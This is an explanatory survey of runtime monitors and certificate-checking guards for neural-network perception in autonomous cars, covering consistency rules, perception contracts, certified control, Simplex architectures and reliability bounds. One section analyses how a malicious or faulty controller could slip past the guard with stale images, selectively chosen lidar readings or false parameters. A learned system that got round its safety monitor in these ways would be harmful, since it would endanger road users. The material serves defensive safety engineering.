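The symbol □ means "in this image and every later one", and ∀a@x means "for every object a in the image, and let x be the image's number". C(a) is the object's class, or 0 if it has none yet, and F is the number of the current image. The formula means that if an object has a class, any object with the same identifier in a later image must have the same class.

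Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this rule on a detection network's output for six successive images from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The network labelled one object a cyclist in the first two images, with confidences of 0.75 and 0.57, but broke the rule in the third by labelling it a pedestrian, with a confidence of 0.65. In the last three images it labelled the object a cyclist, a pedestrian and a cyclist again. All six labels came within a fifth of a second.

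Some of this flicker may come from tracking errors. In the fifth image, the identifier belongs to a narrower box, in almost the same place as a box that had a different identifier in the fourth. The researchers assigned the identifiers by hand and acknowledge that some objects are not tracked correctly. The rule assumes correct tracking, so a monitor cannot distinguish a changed classification from a tracking error that confuses two boxes.

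A guard could enforce this rule on the road by storing the last class for each identifier and comparing it with the new one. The time needed to evaluate other formulas in the language can grow impractically fast with the length of the formula and the recording, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identified a restricted set that a program can check efficiently. They designed their tool for recorded data.

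What the guard should do when the labels break the rule is less clear. Flicker shows that at least one label is wrong but not which one. A car that braked every time would have braked for the KITTI cyclist after less than a tenth of a second. The researchers suggest relaxing the rule when it is too strict, for example by requiring the right class in four images out of five. A planner could also respond more mildly by allowing for the movements of both a cyclist and a pedestrian until the label stops changing.

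Their other rules catch different errors:

- A newly detected object must still be there in the next two images. This would catch a network that detects a person and immediately loses them, but it would also flag someone who walks out of view.
- An object must not jump from one place to another between images. This would catch some tracking errors and false detections.
- Every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. This would catch an object that the network has imagined in empty space.

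Reversing the last rule, so that every solid cluster of lidar points must lie inside a box, would catch objects that the network never reported. But the monitor would then need its own way to separate obstacles from road, as the guard in Perception Simplex does. It would also check occupancy rather than the network's consistency.

Without such a comparison, a consistent error passes every rule. If the network never detects the person in the lane, there is no identifier to follow, and any statement about "every object" in its output can still be true. A network that labels the person as a post in every image also passes the class rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects.

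Consistency rules can also reveal errors in the data that developers treat as ground truth. The same team ran one of their formulas on the labels supplied with KITTI and found mismatches.

### Deriving tolerable errors from the control software

A perception contract is a bound on perception error that engineers derive from what the rest of the system needs to stay safe. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to calculate one. Its main example is a small electric vehicle that follows a lane in a simulator.

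A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each camera image. Further software turns them into two numbers, the vehicle's distance d from the centre of the lane and the angle ψ between its heading and the lane. A short steering program uses these numbers to choose a steering angle. The network is far too large to verify, but the steering program and the equations of the vehicle's motion are not. The method has six steps:

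1. Assume perfect perception, and find a condition that keeps the vehicle safe if it holds at every step. Here the condition is that the tracking error, √(d² + ψ²), does not grow from one step to the next.
2. Divide the possible positions and headings into cells.
3. In each cell, run the network on images for which the true values are known, and fit a linear formula that predicts the reported values from the true ones. The formula captures any systematic bias.
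4. Use an optimisation program to find the report closest to the formula's prediction that would make the steering program break the condition.
5. Set a radius r just below that distance. Any report within r of the prediction is then tolerable.
6. Replace the network with this rule, and use a program-analysis tool to prove that the actual steering code maintains the condition for every tolerable report.

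If z* stands for the true pair of values, z for the reported pair, and A and b for the numbers fitted in step 3, the contract for a cell allows every z that satisfies:

‖z − (A z* + b)‖ ≤ r

Some errors are tolerable because of how the steering program works. It sets the steering angle to ψ + arctan(0.45 d/v), where v is the speed, 2.8 metres per second. If the vehicle is 1 metre from the centre, pointing straight along the lane, and the network reports this correctly, it steers about 9 degrees towards the centre. If the network reports half a metre instead, the vehicle steers about 4.6 degrees and returns more slowly, but the tracking error still shrinks. The vehicle steers away from the centre only if the network places it on the wrong side. That takes an error of more than a metre when the vehicle is 1 metre from the centre, but an error of 6 centimetres is enough when it is 5 centimetres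 away.

The proof shows that the vehicle meets the condition as long as the reports satisfy the contract. Whether the real network satisfies it is a separate question, which Hsieh and colleagues consider well beyond the reach of current verification techniques. They estimate the answer by testing. In each cell, they took at least 300 simulated images and counted how often the network's report was tolerable, a fraction they call precision. With N images, the true precision is at least

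measured precision − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with probability 1 − δ. For 300 images and a probability of 90%, the subtraction is 0.062, so a measured precision of 95% implies a true precision of at least about 89%.

The tests covered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre of a 4-metre lane and heading errors of up to 15 degrees, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. These states were divided into 40, 80 or 160 cells. With 160, several cells had a precision above 90%. Smaller cells helped because the formula fitted the network better, and because a single bad state no longer reduced the radius for a large area. Calculating all 160 contracts took about 18 minutes. Precision also rose when the tests used only two-lane roads, where the network's reports varied less.

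Precision was lowest when the vehicle was very close to the centre and pointing straight ahead. The tracking error there is nearly zero, so almost any mistake makes it grow, and the tolerable radius is close to zero. The vehicle is in no danger there, so the low precision came from an overly strict condition. When the researchers instead required only that the tracking error stay below 1.27, the low-precision area in the centre disappeared. Precision remained low when the vehicle was far to one side and heading further out, states the researchers regard as truly unsafe.

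They also compared the contract with the network in 50 simulated drives of 3 seconds each, using the coarsest set of cells and picking a random tolerable report at each step. On average, the vehicle's tracking error was close to its error with LaneNet. This supports the claim that the contract resembles the network, although at 2.8 metres per second each drive covered only about 8 metres.

The second example is a robot that drives between rows of crops, with a different network, steering program and type of vehicle. It fails if it moves more than 0.38 metres from the middle, where it hits the corn, or turns more than 30 degrees from the row, where its network becomes highly inaccurate. Hsieh and colleagues tested it in five simulated fields, with corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Smaller cells again gave higher precision, and precision was again low in the most dangerous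 corners and where the tracking error was close to zero. The way tracking error is measured for this robot, it can be close to zero when the robot is off centre but already turning back.

These results show that engineers can derive tolerable errors from a safety requirement without defining a lane marking in pixels. The guarantee is limited, however, because the proof covers the vehicle's motion only while perception reports stay within the contract. The lane-keeping vehicle makes ten steering decisions per second, so at 90% precision, an average of one report per second would fall outside the contract. One such report does not cause a crash, because later reports can correct it. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe, because the test images may not match the distribution of conditions on the road.

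### A contract for pedestrians

Lane position suits this method because it is a number, so the size of an error can be measured. A pedestrian detector produces a list of objects, and leaving someone off the list can't be measured as a small error in a number. Engineers could still derive a contract by working backwards from the planner, but it would depend on how the planner uses the list.

If the planner brakes for anything in its path, the contract needs to mention only occupied space. The requirement for the lidar algorithm in Perception Simplex is of this kind. If the planner allows for pedestrians stepping into the road but not for posts moving, mistaking one for the other can cause a collision, so the contract has to mention pedestrians. Engineers still wouldn't have to define pedestrians in pixels, but they would rely on labels or a simulation to identify them when testing the network.

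This may be good enough for offline testing, and developers could use the contract to see which of the network's mistakes to worry about. A guard on the road would still not have the true value to compare with the network's report.

In lane keeping, another sensor could supply that value. Hsieh and colleagues suggest using accurate sensors such as GPS to label camera images, and a guard with accurate GPS and a map of the lane could check the camera's reports. GPS does not show where pedestrians are, so a guard for pedestrians would need a sensor that detects them, or at least that something is there.

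A guard can also use the contract's test results without knowing the true value. Precision was higher in some cells and conditions than in others, and Hsieh and colleagues propose using such results to define where a system may operate. A guard could use a light sensor and a map to detect when the light or the type of road was outside the range in which the network usually satisfied its contract, and then slow or stop the vehicle. Restricting the vehicle to certain positions in the lane would be harder, because a guard that relied on the camera to locate the vehicle could place it in the wrong cell whenever the network was wrong.

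## The position that the learned system should supply evidence

A perception contract tells engineers which errors matter, but on the road a guard still has nothing to check the network's report against unless it interprets sensor data itself. In *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars*, Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues (2019) consider it impractical for a car's guard to do this. To avoid both misses and false stops, the guard would need perception as sophisticated as the main controller's, because it would have to distinguish a running pedestrian from a windblown plastic bag. Daniel Jackson, the first author, is a computer scientist at MIT, not the Michael Jackson of the lift example. Two of his co-authors work at the Toyota Research Institute.

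Their alternative, certified control, gives the guard less to do. The main controller, which includes the learned perception and the planner, proposes an action and sends the guard a certificate, which is evidence that the action is safe. The guard allows the action if the certificate passes its checks, and otherwise substitutes a safe action, such as braking.

In a longer paper, *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) name three properties that a guard should have. It should be simple enough to verify, tolerant enough to intervene only when necessary, and sensitive enough to prevent collisions in a wide range of typical conditions. They argue that a guard with its own perception cannot have all three. Snow is one difficulty, because lidar light reflects off snowflakes. A guard that braked whenever a tenth of the lidar points ahead were too close might miss a motorcycle,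 which would account for fewer points. Lowering the threshold to catch the motorcycle would make the car brake for snow, and adding a filter to recognise snow would make the guard harder to verify.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose somebody asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them by hand means trying one divisor after another, up to 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the factors, because a wrong pair gives a wrong product.

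In proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, a program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the receiving computer only has to check the proof. *Planning to Stop* (2026), a paper on robots that must come to a safe stop, cites certified control as an application of the same idea to vehicles.

Some claims have no such gap. Jackson and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. If the networks match, a list pairing the points of one with the points of the other is easy to check. If they don't, a checker would apparently have to try every possible pairing, although probabilistic methods can help.

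Lidar makes it possible to check the claim "the lane is empty", even though claims about an absence seem difficult to check. A beam that reflects off something 60 metres away has travelled that distance without hitting anything else, so the returning light is evidence that the space along its path is empty. A factory light curtain relies on the same kind of evidence.

### A certificate for a clear lane

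The 2019 paper describes a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 100 metres behind another car. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The controller proposes speeding up to 20 metres per second, which would increase the stopping distance to 40 metres. The controller sends the guard the current speed, signed by a unit that measures wheel rotation, along with some lidar points on the car ahead, the claimed distance and the proposed action. The guard checks the signatures and timestamps, confirms that no point is nearer than the claimed distance, and calculates whether the car could stop in time.

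A few points on the car ahead do not rule out something smaller standing between the beams. The 2021 paper therefore specifies where the points must be. The full scheme works as follows:

1. The lidar signs each reading with a key that the controller does not have.
2. The controller discards points that it attributes to snow. The researchers used a conventional filter that looks for points with few neighbours, but a learned one could do the same job.
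3. From the remaining points, the controller selects horizontal rows that cross the lane, all of them beyond the car's stopping distance. It sends these points and the height of each row to the guard.
4. The guard checks that the readings came from the lidar and are recent.
5. It checks that no point is closer than the stopping distance.
6. It checks that the rows span a rectangle representing the lane's cross-section, from side to side and from top to bottom.
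7. It checks that neighbouring points in a row, and neighbouring rows, are no farther apart than set limits, and that each point is close to its row's stated height.
8. If every check passes, the car drives on. Otherwise the guard intervenes.

The points are at different distances, so the guard first works out where each beam crossed an imaginary upright plane at the stopping distance D. For a point f metres ahead of the lidar, r metres to the right and u metres up, the crossing point is:

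(f, r, u) → (D, rD/f, uD/f)

The safety argument depends on how closely the selected points are spaced. If neighbouring points on a line are at most δ apart, and the first and last are within δ of the ends, then every stretch of the line longer than δ contains at least one point. An obstacle wider than the largest gap in a row and taller than the largest gap between rows must therefore block at least one selected beam. That beam would have reflected off the obstacle, and its point would have failed the distance check.

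Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the guard's code carries out the checks on position and spacing. They also used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to confirm the fact about points on a line for rows of up to about 100 points. Their limit on an obstacle's height is slightly too small. They set it at the maximum spacing between rows plus the maximum distance that a point may stray from its row, but points in the lower row may stray downwards while those in the upper row stray upwards. If rows may be 30 centimetres apart and points may stray by 5, the gap can reach 40 centimetres, not 35. The correction is easy, but Z3 could not have found the mistake, because the researchers gave it only the fact about points on a line.

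The controller leaves out the points it attributes to snow, and the guard checks whether enough beams got past the flakes. The guard therefore doesn't need to recognise snow.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car with a 16-row lidar. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the guard accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded the lidar points from plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches. The missing points left gaps wider than the limit, and the guard rejected the certificate.

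The guard had 32 lines of code, and the controller software that produced the certificate had 2,162. The researchers wrote only 98 of those 2,162 lines, and the other 2,064 belonged to two general-purpose libraries. The full count is still a fair measure of what engineers would otherwise have to verify, because a guard that filtered snow itself would depend on the same libraries. Small choices about the certificate also mattered. In the first version the guard sorted the points, and moving the sorting to the controller made verification nearly trivial.

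These experiments show that the scheme can work, but the paper gives no rate of false stops. Wang's (2020) MIT thesis on the same tests, *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception*, describes them as demonstrations "in simple scenarios". MIT CSAIL's project page, *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, also reports successful tests of the lidar guard in the CARLA driving simulator but gives no figures.

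The lidar experiments also omitted the signatures. In separate timing tests, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds when the lidar and the guard shared a secret key. One public-key method took 18 milliseconds and another took more than 500, so whether the scheme is fast enough depends on the method.

An open road may not supply enough evidence, because a beam that hits nothing returns no light. Suppose the lidar is 2 metres above a flat road and the stopping distance is 20 metres. A beam that is 1.5 metres above the road at 20 metres has dropped half a metre, so it would reach the road at 80 metres, beyond the range of the Waymo lidar. A beam that is 2 metres or higher at that distance would never reach the road. To show that the lane is clear at those heights, the controller needs something farther away to reflect the light, such as a building or another vehicle. Without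 such an object, a strict guard would stop the car on an empty road.

### A certificate for lane markings

The clear-lane certificate is useful only if its rectangle is in the right place, so the group designed a second certificate for the position of the lane. It contains a signed camera image, two curves for the left and right lane lines as seen from above, a matrix that converts between this overhead view and the camera view, and brightness thresholds for picking out the markings.

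The guard first tests the geometry. The two lines must be parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US freeway. It then tests whether the lines match the image:

1. It marks every pixel that is bright or lies on an edge.
2. It converts the two curves into the camera's view.
3. It builds a filter in the shape of each curve, which gives a high score to a thin line of that shape and a low one to a broad bright patch.
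4. It slides the filter across that side of the image and finds the best match.
5. It accepts the line only if the best match is strong enough and lies on the claimed curve.

Jackson and colleagues ran the guard on recorded drives by openpilot, a driver-assistance system that finds lanes with a neural network. The recordings included ordinary streets and a rainy night. The guard caught several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. Each certificate took up about 45 kilobytes, mostly the image, and checking it took 0.18 seconds on a laptop. A car at 50 km/h covers 2.5 metres in that time. The researchers consider the check too slow for production, but within a factor of ten of the speed needed.

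The guard also rejected some correct lanes. In one case the paint was badly faded, and in others a queue of cars at a traffic light hid the markings. A guard that braked each time would stop a car whose perception was working. The researchers respond that certified control only exposes the weak evidence the car was already relying on, and that self-driving cars may need better road markings.

To test the model car, they laid tape on the floor as lane markings and added misplaced pieces to confuse a simple lane detector. The guard rejected the bad lane lines every time. It had 325 lines of code, including library calls, while the controller had 1,072. This is a much smaller reduction in code than with lidar, although the controller would be far larger if it used a neural network like openpilot's.

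Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, which is probably why a Tesla almost hit a barrier in a video the researchers cite. Their geometric test rejected an image from the video, but another false line might pass both tests. They therefore built a third certificate, which adds lidar points on the claimed lines so that the guard can check that the lines are on the ground. When they raised one strip of tape on a platform so that it still looked like a lane line in the camera image, the guard rejected it. But the guard did not check the position of the ground, which the controller also supplied, so the software that finds the ground would still need verification.

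### Which claims have evidence that a simple program can check

The certificates cover emptiness, geometry and consistency between a claim and the sensor data. Engineers can write down a rule for each. Unlike a pixel, a lidar point carries physical information by itself, because light must have travelled to that place and back. The 2019 paper concluded that no selection of pixels could convincingly support a camera system's claims. The later lane certificate partly overcomes this problem because highway lanes have a standard width. Jackson and colleagues still call it inherently less trustworthy than the lidar certificate, since a lane line is a social convention rather than a physical obstacle.

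The controller has no comparable evidence to send for the claim "This is a pedestrian." It could send the part of the image that shows the person, but the guard would then have to decide whether that part shows a person, which is the original problem. Jackson and colleagues suggest that techniques for finding which regions of an image influenced a network might help supply evidence. These techniques would show the guard where to look, but the guard would still need a way to tell whether a person is there.

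As with an occupancy guard, the car can stop for a person without this evidence, because no set of real lidar points can fill the gap where the person stands.

The missing evidence matters when the controller plans to drive on despite an object. A blowing plastic bag blocks the beams much as a person would, and the controller cannot prove that it is only a bag. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their guard cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size. Certified control therefore does not solve the 2019 paper's opening example. It can handle snow because enough beams pass between the flakes, but a bag blocks a whole patch of beams.

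Certificates also exist for control, where engineers can state the conditions mathematically. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor for a learned controller paired with a learned function that certifies the controller's safety. The monitor checks whether the function still meets its defining conditions in the region the system is about to enter, and triggers a fail-safe action if it does not. The researchers demonstrated the monitor on a simulated satellite rendezvous.

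### Whether a wrong controller could pass the checks

When engineers imagine the complex part as malicious, certified control does better than a guard that relies on the network's list of objects. Nothing stops a malicious network from leaving a person off that list. In certified control, leaving out the lidar points that hit the person creates a gap, and the network would need the lidar's key to invent points to fill it. Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore calls the certificate unforgeable and writes that even a malicious agent could not convince the guard that an unsafe situation is safe.

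The group tested part of this claim with the lane certificate. They wrote four malicious controllers: one proposed wrong lane lines, one altered the image or its timestamp, one sent old images, and one sent nothing. The guard detected all four attacks. It rejected images more than 0.8 seconds old and stopped the car if no certificate arrived within that time. A car at 50 km/h covers about 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, so an image the guard accepts can still be noticeably out of date.

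Richmond's claim is too strong, because a controller can mislead the guard using only genuine readings. In the 2019 paper's example, a trailer carries a pile of pipes, and some beams pass through the pipes and reflect off something beyond. A certificate made from those beams would place the obstacle too far away. A guard that received all the readings would also have those from beams that hit the trailer, but here the controller chooses which readings it gets. The researchers suggest requiring more points, and doubt that an attacker could often exploit this.

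The permitted gaps also limit what the guard can catch. *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the 2021 paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives figures for one setting. A certificate at that setting rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At 96 metres, it would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Scaling these figures gives a gap of 50 centimetres at about 53 metres, so beyond that distance a controller that mistook a pedestrian 50 centimetres wide for snow could still produce a valid certificate. Smaller gaps require more points, and at this setting a certificate averaged 3 kilobytes and took tens of milliseconds to check.

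The published checks also take some of their limits from the certificate. In the lidar version, these include the stopping distance and the largest permitted gap, so a faulty controller could pass by stating a short stopping distance or a huge permitted gap. In the lane version, the controller supplies the matrix that converts between the two views, and the wrong matrix can turn almost any two straight lines in the image into parallel lines 12 feet apart. A carmaker would have to build these values into the guard or get them from trusted units, as the 2019 design does with the car's speed.

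The remaining errors come from the validity assumptions. The 2019 paper lists boulders rolling down a mountainside, an unusually slippery road and a road that has collapsed in an earthquake. A certificate that contains no evidence about these hazards can be correct in every detail and still let the car drive into danger.

A faulty controller can also cause a needless stop by failing to produce a good certificate when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think stopping a car whose software has failed is reasonable, but they concede that this is a problem when stopping is risky. For example, braking could cause a crash if a lorry is close behind. The 2019 paper suggests giving the guard direct access to sensors to check whether braking is safe, which would bring back some of the perception that certificates were meant to remove.

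### Letting the guard use learned outputs

Certified control requires evidence for what the learned system reports. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues published in May 2026, instead lets a verified guard use some learned outputs without checking them. It extends Perception Simplex, whose lidar guard can only stop the car and treats everything in its field of view as if it were in the car's lane. A car parked in the next lane can therefore trigger an emergency stop. The guard could avoid this by using lane boundaries, but those come from a learned component.

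To find out when this is acceptable, Bansal and colleagues represent the driving software as a graph. Each node is a function, such as lane detection or planning, and each arrow shows that one function depends on another. A fault travels along an arrow with some probability. The arrows never form a loop, and every path ends at the same final function, such as the planner. The researchers then classify each learned function by its position relative to the learned obstacle detector, the component the guard protects against.

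| Class | Connection to the obstacle detector | Example | Can the guard use its output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No path in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream | A path leads from it to the detector | Preprocessing of sensor data | No |
| Downstream | A path leads from the detector to it | Planning | Left for future work |

The guard cannot use upstream functions because a single fault in preprocessing could corrupt both the detector and the guard. Using a downstream function would create a loop in which each cycle's output affects the next, and the model does not cover changes over time.

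For independent functions, the researchers compare the probability that the final function fails under each design. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane detection fault makes the final function fail, f₂ the probability that an obstacle detection fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane detection fault corrupts the guard.

| What is faulty | No guard | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
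|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Obstacle detection only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

Perception Simplex guarantees safety only when obstacle detection alone is faulty. Synergistic Simplex keeps that guarantee but is more likely to fail when another component is also faulty. If f₁ is 0.3, f₂ is 0.8 and f₃ is 0.5, the probability of failure is 86% without a guard, 30% with Perception Simplex and 58% with Synergistic Simplex.

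Bansal and colleagues consider this acceptable because a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. They write that faulty lane detection introduces no new failure modes. But suppose the network misses a person in the lane and the lane detector misplaces the boundary, so that the person appears to be in the next lane. The old guard would brake for that person, while the new one would only release the throttle.

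Their definition of independence also allows the two functions to share a source, because it requires only that no path lead from one to the other. A fault in a shared preprocessing stage could make both wrong at once, and so could low sun if both use the same camera. The guarantee therefore depends on how often the two fail together, which the researchers did not measure. A lane certificate like the one Jackson's group designed could provide some check on the boundaries, though it would cause more false stops where the paint is faded.

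The researchers tested the design in CARLA with stationary obstacles, clear weather and no other traffic. The learned system was TransFuser++, a network that turns camera and lidar data into driving commands. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each scenario.

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it every time with the network alone. Both guards stopped the car every time, and no run completed the route. The designs' results differed when the obstacle was in the next lane, though none of those runs ended in a collision.

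| Obstacle in the next lane | Runs that completed the route | Average time for completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The new guard kept the car moving because, for most obstacles in the next lane, it released the throttle instead of braking. It still braked when the lane boundaries suggested that the obstacle slightly overlapped the car's lane. The improvement is large, but it comes from ten runs of one simple scene. The researchers also assumed that lane detection was correct, so they did not test the new guard with incorrect lane detection, where it is weaker than the old one.

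Synergistic Simplex also sends information from the guard to the planner. When the guard rejects an action, it can send the location of the missed obstacle so that the planner can propose a way around it. TransFuser++ cannot accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested this link separately in the nuPlan simulator, with an obstacle in the car's lane. The car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs (74%) by changing lanes before it reached the point where the guard would have braked. In the other runs, the planner did not respond early enough. The researchers have not yet tested both links in one driving system.

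## What an integrity rating covers, and what it leaves to assumptions

Supporters of the occupancy guard believe it avoids the problem of the missing specification. Engineers can write down "detect anything solid above this size within this distance", build a small program that does it, and get the program rated to a high integrity level. Sceptics reply that whatever makes a street hard to perceive has only moved into the validity assumptions, and that a highly rated guard protects nobody when those assumptions are false. Which side is right depends on what a rating covers and how often the assumptions fail.

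### The faults that a rating covers

A SIL, PL or ASIL applies to a safety function that someone has already specified. To earn one, developers must show that the hardware will rarely fail dangerously and that their process was strict enough to keep design errors out of the hardware and software. For a guard that runs continuously, SIL 2 and PL d both allow between one dangerous hardware failure in ten million hours and one in a million. The higher rate is about one failure in 114 years of continuous running.

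These rates leave out the hours when everything works as designed but the sensor still cannot detect the person. ISO 26262 likewise covers only malfunctions and leaves such cases to ISO 21448. A guard could therefore meet ASIL D and still fail to detect a person in fog.

The IEC standard for factory scanners covers more than an integrity rating. It grades scanners partly on their probability of detection and their performance under environmental influences. A scanner must keep detecting the test piece despite interfering light, ageing components and indirect reflections. These conditions are part of the written requirement, so a scanner that fails under them fails the standard.

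The standard does not cover other decisions, including the size of the detection zone and which machine states count as hazardous. Even if a scanner responds every time, a worker could lose a hand because an engineer made the zone too small.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an aircraft monitor that worked correctly and made an emergency worse. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. One of its monitors checked for faults in a data bus, which carries sensor readings between computers, by testing whether the readings were physically plausible. It treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The stalled aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a bus reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

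The monitor had met its requirement, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a faulty bus, so more rigorous verification of the monitor would not have helped.

### The chance that both parts fail

Littlewood and Rushby's main result is about how much safety a simple component adds to a complex one. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its developers had to show that it would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it could plausibly have no design faults.

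They call the complex part A and the simple part B, and describe them with two different kinds of probability. For A, they use the probability p_A that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For B, they use the probability p_B that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. They prove that:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof has three steps:

1. Both can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails.
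2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next, so knowing that it is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The third step does not work for two complex components that both fail occasionally, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose two learned detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and all their misses occur in the hardest 1% of encounters. Each then misses one in ten of the hard cases. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, both miss the same person in 1 encounter in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product of their individual miss rates.

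If the learned system misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the guard is imperfect with probability 1 in 100, both fail in at most 1 encounter in a million. The guard's figure is modest, since Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, thoroughly verified components.

The figure for the learned system is harder to establish. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, if each kind of case appears in the tests as often as it would in real use and the testers can reliably recognise a wrong answer. To show a rate no higher than 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, developers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, all correctly labelled.

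In practice, assessors don't know either probability exactly, and their doubts about the two parts may be linked. If A fails a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirement, and the developers of B may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that a common cause defeats both parts, which changes the bound to:

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

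Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates of the two probabilities when there is no common cause. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, C is 1 in 100,000, P_A is 1 in 1,000 and P_B is 1 in 100. The total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a common-cause probability below 1 in 100,000.

### What "perfect" means on a street

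In Littlewood and Rushby's definition, a perfect component never suffers a critical failure. They distinguish perfection from proven correctness, because a proof shows only that a component meets its specification, and the specification may be flawed.

By this definition, a lidar guard on a public road is certainly imperfect, because in thick enough fog it will miss someone. That makes p_B equal to 1, so the bound is just p_A, the failure rate of the learned system alone. The guard doesn't lower the bound, even if it would stop the car in nearly every encounter.

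Engineers can recover a useful bound by redefining a perfect guard as one that meets its written requirement whenever its validity assumptions hold. They then have to count separately the encounters in which the assumptions fail. If q is the probability of such an encounter, and a is the probability that the learned system misses the person in one, the same reasoning gives:

P(both miss) ≤ p_A × p_B + q × a

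The second term is calculated as if the guard catches nothing when its assumptions fail. If they fail in 1 encounter in 1,000, and the learned system misses 1 person in 100 in those encounters, this term is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the first term of 1 in a million. The table shows the total, in misses per million encounters, after different improvements.

| Case | Guard's own faults | Failed assumptions | Total |
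|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Guard imperfect with probability 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 10 | About 10 |
| Assumptions fail in 1 encounter in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Learned system misses only 1 in 10,000 when assumptions fail | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Making the assumptions hold more often removes most of the misses, whereas cutting the guard's probability of imperfection by a factor of a hundred removes less than a tenth of them.

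The last row shows why it matters whether the same conditions impair both the guard and the learned system. The guard's failed assumptions would hardly matter if fog affected only the guard, but fog also affects cameras, and the learned system may use the same lidar as the guard. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for mechanisms that a monitor shares with the component it watches, with sensors as their main example. They also cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which software mishandled false spikes in the readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. That software had no diverse backup, unlike the rest of the flight control system.

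A monitor can also be ineffective because its designers distrust it. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was wrongly judged healthy, although it could not send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor checking how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier. They recommend taking the conditions that a monitor checks directly from the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe.

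This advice favours an occupancy guard, because "the path ahead is clear" is closer to the safety requirement than any statement about how the network classifies objects. But Littlewood and Rushby also warn that a monitored condition may track the real danger better in some cases than others. Proving the monitor correct does not show how reliably the condition tracks the danger, so engineers have to measure that.

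### How often weather interferes

*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports how often bad weather occurred at one site and how it affected sensors. The UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office set up radars, lidars and cameras at Cardington in England, facing fixed targets up to 250 metres away. The sensors ran day and night from January 2022 to March 2024, with some gaps, alongside an unusually dense set of weather instruments.

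Mist or fog reduced visibility below 1,000 metres for 206 hours, or about 1% of the time. It rained for 1,062 hours, or about 5%. These conditions are far more common than the hardware failures that an integrity level limits, but most of them would not blind a guard that only needs to detect objects within 30 metres. Their share of encounters also differs from their share of hours, because fewer people are on the street at 5 a.m. in fog.

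The researchers published detailed results from a few days. On 26 August 2022, fog reduced visibility to 49 metres. As the fog cleared, the light that a lidar received from its targets grew stronger until visibility reached about 750 metres, then levelled off. In very heavy rain on 20 October, with a peak of 112 millimetres per hour, the lidar signal fell and then recovered. In lighter rain later that day, the signal was not strongly related to either the rain rate or the visibility. The lidar targets were highly reflective, so these results don't show what would happen with dark clothing.

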